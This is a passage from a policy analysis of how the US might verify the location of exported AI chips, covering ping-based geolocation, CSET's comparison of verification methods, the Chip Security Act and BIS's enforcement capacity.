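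A slow answer proves much less. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the server, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and the delay may just come from a busy network. Congestion only ever adds time, so the server can try many times and keep the fastest answer. Each millisecond the equipment spends on processing adds another 150 km to the range. That hardly matters in Johor, but Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer in under a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

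IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the method in 2024. It describes the method as less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and estimates that the servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run. With satellite positioning, a device works out its own position and reports it, so officials have to trust the report. *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law journal note, calls such methods "asset-reported" and distinguishes them from methods based on delay or network layout.

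Engineers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update that lets its chips communicate with the servers.

### CSET's comparison of five methods

The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. It judges five families of methods by four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if a regulator can confirm the result, accurate if the result is close enough to the truth to be useful, secure if an owner can't easily falsify the result, and repeatable if the regulator can do the check again later.

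| Method | What happens | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits the site and identifies the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches a walk through the site | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the operator's chips | No |
| Geolocation by satellite or network layout | A position comes from GPS or from the networks a chip uses | No |
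| Geolocation by ping | A server times the chip's answer | Yes |

Feldgoise tells Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that all the methods that failed did so at least partly because of security. Some also failed on accuracy or because a regulator couldn't verify them. The researchers recommend that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which only two methods currently do.

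They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling for each what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each method would probably detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows why pings have such an advantage. Suppose 2,000 foreign data centres hold American chips and five of them have sent theirs to China. Each inspection costs $20,000. Inspectors who choose sites at random find a diverter once in 400 visits, at a cost of

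400 × $20,000 = $8 million

for each one they find. Now suppose that every site also has to answer pings. The five diverters don't give satisfactory answers, and neither do 20 honest sites that have network trouble or haven't unpacked their servers. Visiting all 25 costs $500,000. Even if the ping servers cost another $1 million in the same month, the total comes to

$1.5 million ÷ 5 = $300,000

per diverter. The cost of inspections rises with every building, while one server can ping thousands of chips in different buildings for hardly more than the cost of pinging one.

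The 10 million scenarios are good evidence that CSET's ranking doesn't depend on a particular guess about the price of an inspection or the share of diverted chips. But a mistake common to all the scenarios could still make the ranking wrong. For instance, the whole comparison would shift if pings turned out to be much easier to fool than the researchers believed.

The comparison also counts detected chips, but detecting a chip in Shenzhen does not remove it from there. Feldgoise expects pings to help BIS by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but thinks no one can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. The CSET researchers say that pings have serious limitations and would add a small number of physical inspections, mainly to follow up on suspicious results.

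Avellar reaches a similar conclusion but adds that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because nobody has switched them on. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments with a high risk of diversion. These devices can follow a crate for part of this journey, but officials have to suspect the buyer before the crate leaves.

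### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, or move to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Secretary of Commerce decides which mechanisms qualify, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

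Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's description of the original bill.

Faisal describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and inventory tools are among the methods that CSET found insecure. If the Commerce Department accepts these tools, companies could comply with the law while giving BIS little more than an operator's own records.

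Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that audits under the audit option need only be "periodic", not random or at short notice, so an operator might know when to expect them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the deadline, which is longer than in the 2025 version, and suspects that chip industry lobbying is the reason. The Commerce Department could fix both problems itself, since it may act before the deadline and write stricter audit rules.

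The wording on techniques could limit it more. The committee's text calls for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the Act becomes law. This protects companies from having to install something that doesn't exist yet, but it could also give them grounds to resist better techniques developed later.

Supporters and opponents disagree about what the Act forbids. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes it as explicitly prohibiting kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Commerce Department therefore couldn't use the Act to demand a kill switch,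 but the quoted clause wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

The Act is now part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) summarised the two versions of that bill in October, when the full House had passed one and the Senate Armed Services Committee the other. On December 3, Tim Scott gave the last approval that the negotiators needed for the chip measures. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, so the details may still change. If the president signs the bill this month and the one-year deadline survives, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027.

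### Is it feasible?

The bill has supporters in both parties. Senator Warren wants sellers to tag every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to", which is about as much as a ping can show. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) writes of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". This exaggerates, since five well-known American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but it is fair enough for chips that pass through several resellers.

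The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

Nvidia seems to have been more relaxed about the bill's requirements in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Because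 the evidence is Foster's memory of private conversations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes a little far when it states without qualification that Nvidia "agrees" it can do this.

Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence that chips can be tracked, and it makes it hard for the company to argue otherwise. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. On November 30, 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track processors for American government audits.

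Whether location checks are feasible depends on whether the customer is honest. Software that locates an honest customer's chips is useful for finding a server that a distributor has misplaced. To serve the Act's purpose, it must also work when the customer is a smuggler, and the industry has some reason to call that "untested". The H100 demonstrations show that the timing works, but not how it would perform for years on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want it to fail.

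### Can a smuggler get around it?

An owner with enough skill and determination could defeat any of these checks, including physical inspections. Smugglers have already passed compliance inspections by deception, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). Researchers are trying to make pings more secure. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) describes a method that identifies each chip by measurable differences in its hardware. In small tests, the method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly.

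A check that some people can defeat may still be worthwhile if defeating it is expensive. How much this helps depends on the size of the smuggling scheme. Suppose that a smuggler makes a profit of $15,000 on each chip and that getting around the check costs $3 million, however many chips there are. (The second figure is invented.) For someone moving 1,000 chips, this comes to

$3 million ÷ 1,000 = $3,000 per chip,

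a fifth of the profit. For someone moving 50,000 it is $60 per chip, which is negligible. Pings would then discourage small smugglers much more than large ones. That would be useful because small schemes are probably the ones that BIS is worst at noticing, but the largest schemes seem to move most of the compute. To deter those, the check has to impose a cost on every chip, or BIS has to notice large schemes by other means.

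### Tenants and trust abroad

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more basic objection that a chip's location does not show who is using it. It recommends that the government instead vet customers, oversee resellers and monitor cloud services.

This is correct about renting, and better pings won't change it. But it's a weak reason to reject pings, because a government can check both locations and customers. Location records even help somewhat with checking tenants, because BIS can only ask operators about their customers if it knows the operators exist, and it can find a data centre whose chips respond to pings. The article also describes real-time tracking of chips as infeasible at scale, but a regulator that wants to know whether chips have left Malaysia only needs a successful ping every week or two.

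The objection about foreign buyers is harder to judge. CSIS warns that customers abroad may turn to suppliers whose products lack American compliance features. For now they have few alternatives, since Huawei produces only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia and has plenty of demand in China. But a government planning data centres for the 2030s may be less willing to depend on American chips.

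A ping is fairly harmless because it reveals roughly how far away a chip is and nothing about what the chip is calculating. Under the Act, companies rather than the government would have to show that their chips are in authorised places. A military or a bank that keeps its data centre off the internet could choose audits instead.

Foreign buyers have more reason to worry about future requirements. The 2024 IAPS proposal mentions that regulators could lock or slow down chips in forbidden places once other on-chip mechanisms exist. The Act doesn't require this, but foreign buyers can't be sure that a later Congress won't.

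*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the mandate is itself a security risk because hackers could attack whatever companies add to the chips. This is a good reason to keep the added software small and let outsiders test it. The paper also objects that passing the Act through the defence bill has inhibited debate, which is a fair criticism, given that the final text was still unpublished days before Congress was likely to vote on it.

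### Who follows up the leads?

Pings produce leads, and somebody has to investigate them. In the example above, 20 honest sites gave unsatisfactory answers. If the number were 200, inspectors would have 205 sites to visit each month, or 2,460 a year, at a cost of

2,460 × $20,000 ≈ $49 million.

That is nearly all of BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls, which CNAS put at $55 million. Finding each diverter would still cost far less than with random visits, but BIS couldn't afford to do much else. The rate of false alarms may therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the timing.

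BIS already has staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks that could slow even the chip exports the Trump administration wants to encourage, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article from April. Since then, the November rule has given BIS five more countries' licence applications to review. The $450 million requested for 2027 would help, but new investigators need time to learn the work.

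To reduce the work for BIS, Avellar suggests having independent auditors do the checking. BIS would accredit them, though no such system exists yet. Auditors could resolve most false alarms by asking for a photograph of an unopened crate or a record of a network failure, then pass the cases that remained suspicious to BIS. BIS would have to prevent operators from choosing lenient auditors, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report few problems.

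BIS also depends on tips from companies, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes an agency that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training for exporters has slowed. Higher fines give sellers a stronger reason to investigate a customer whose chips have stopped responding, but a small distributor may not know what to look for.

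### What BIS would still miss

Location checks would help most with chips that leave their declared destination after delivery. No one could see that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for at Megaspeed until Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites. Pings would have revealed this soon after each delivery, because the missing chips would not have responded.

The Supermicro case gives an idea of what earlier warning might be worth. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to the front company. Suppose that deliveries ran at a steady $250 million a month. (This rate is invented.) If missing answers had led officials to stop deliveries after three months, the loss would have been

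3 × $250 million = $750 million,

less than a third of the total sent. At the pace alleged for late April to mid-May 2025, when $510 million worth reached China in about three weeks, a warning after three months would have saved much less. The servers already in China would have stayed there. The saving comes entirely from refusing the next order, so BIS would have to warn every seller, including the distributors and server makers that kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped.

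| Gap in enforcement | What location checks would add |
|---|---|
| Chips sent on to China after delivery | Early warning, if somebody follows it up |
| Chips in transit or in storage | Little until somebody switches them on |
| Chips bought for use in the United States and smuggled out | Little, unless sellers enrol domestic chips too |
| Chips already in China | Almost nothing |
| Chinese tenants of foreign data centres | The address of an operator to question |
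| Dies that a foundry makes for a shell company | Nothing |
| Forbidden training runs | The location of some chips, but not what they compute |

The committee's wording covers exports and transfers abroad but not domestic sales. A seller would therefore have no duty to enrol chips for a buyer who claims to be equipping a data centre in Texas. Nvidia could close this gap by enrolling every chip it sells, although American customers might object.

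For limits on training runs, the main benefit would be a more reliable list of chips. Random inspections work only on chips that appear on a list, and regular pings would show which entries were out of date. But the list would cover only American chips sold abroad under the new rules, and a government planning a secret training run could use older chips or make its own.
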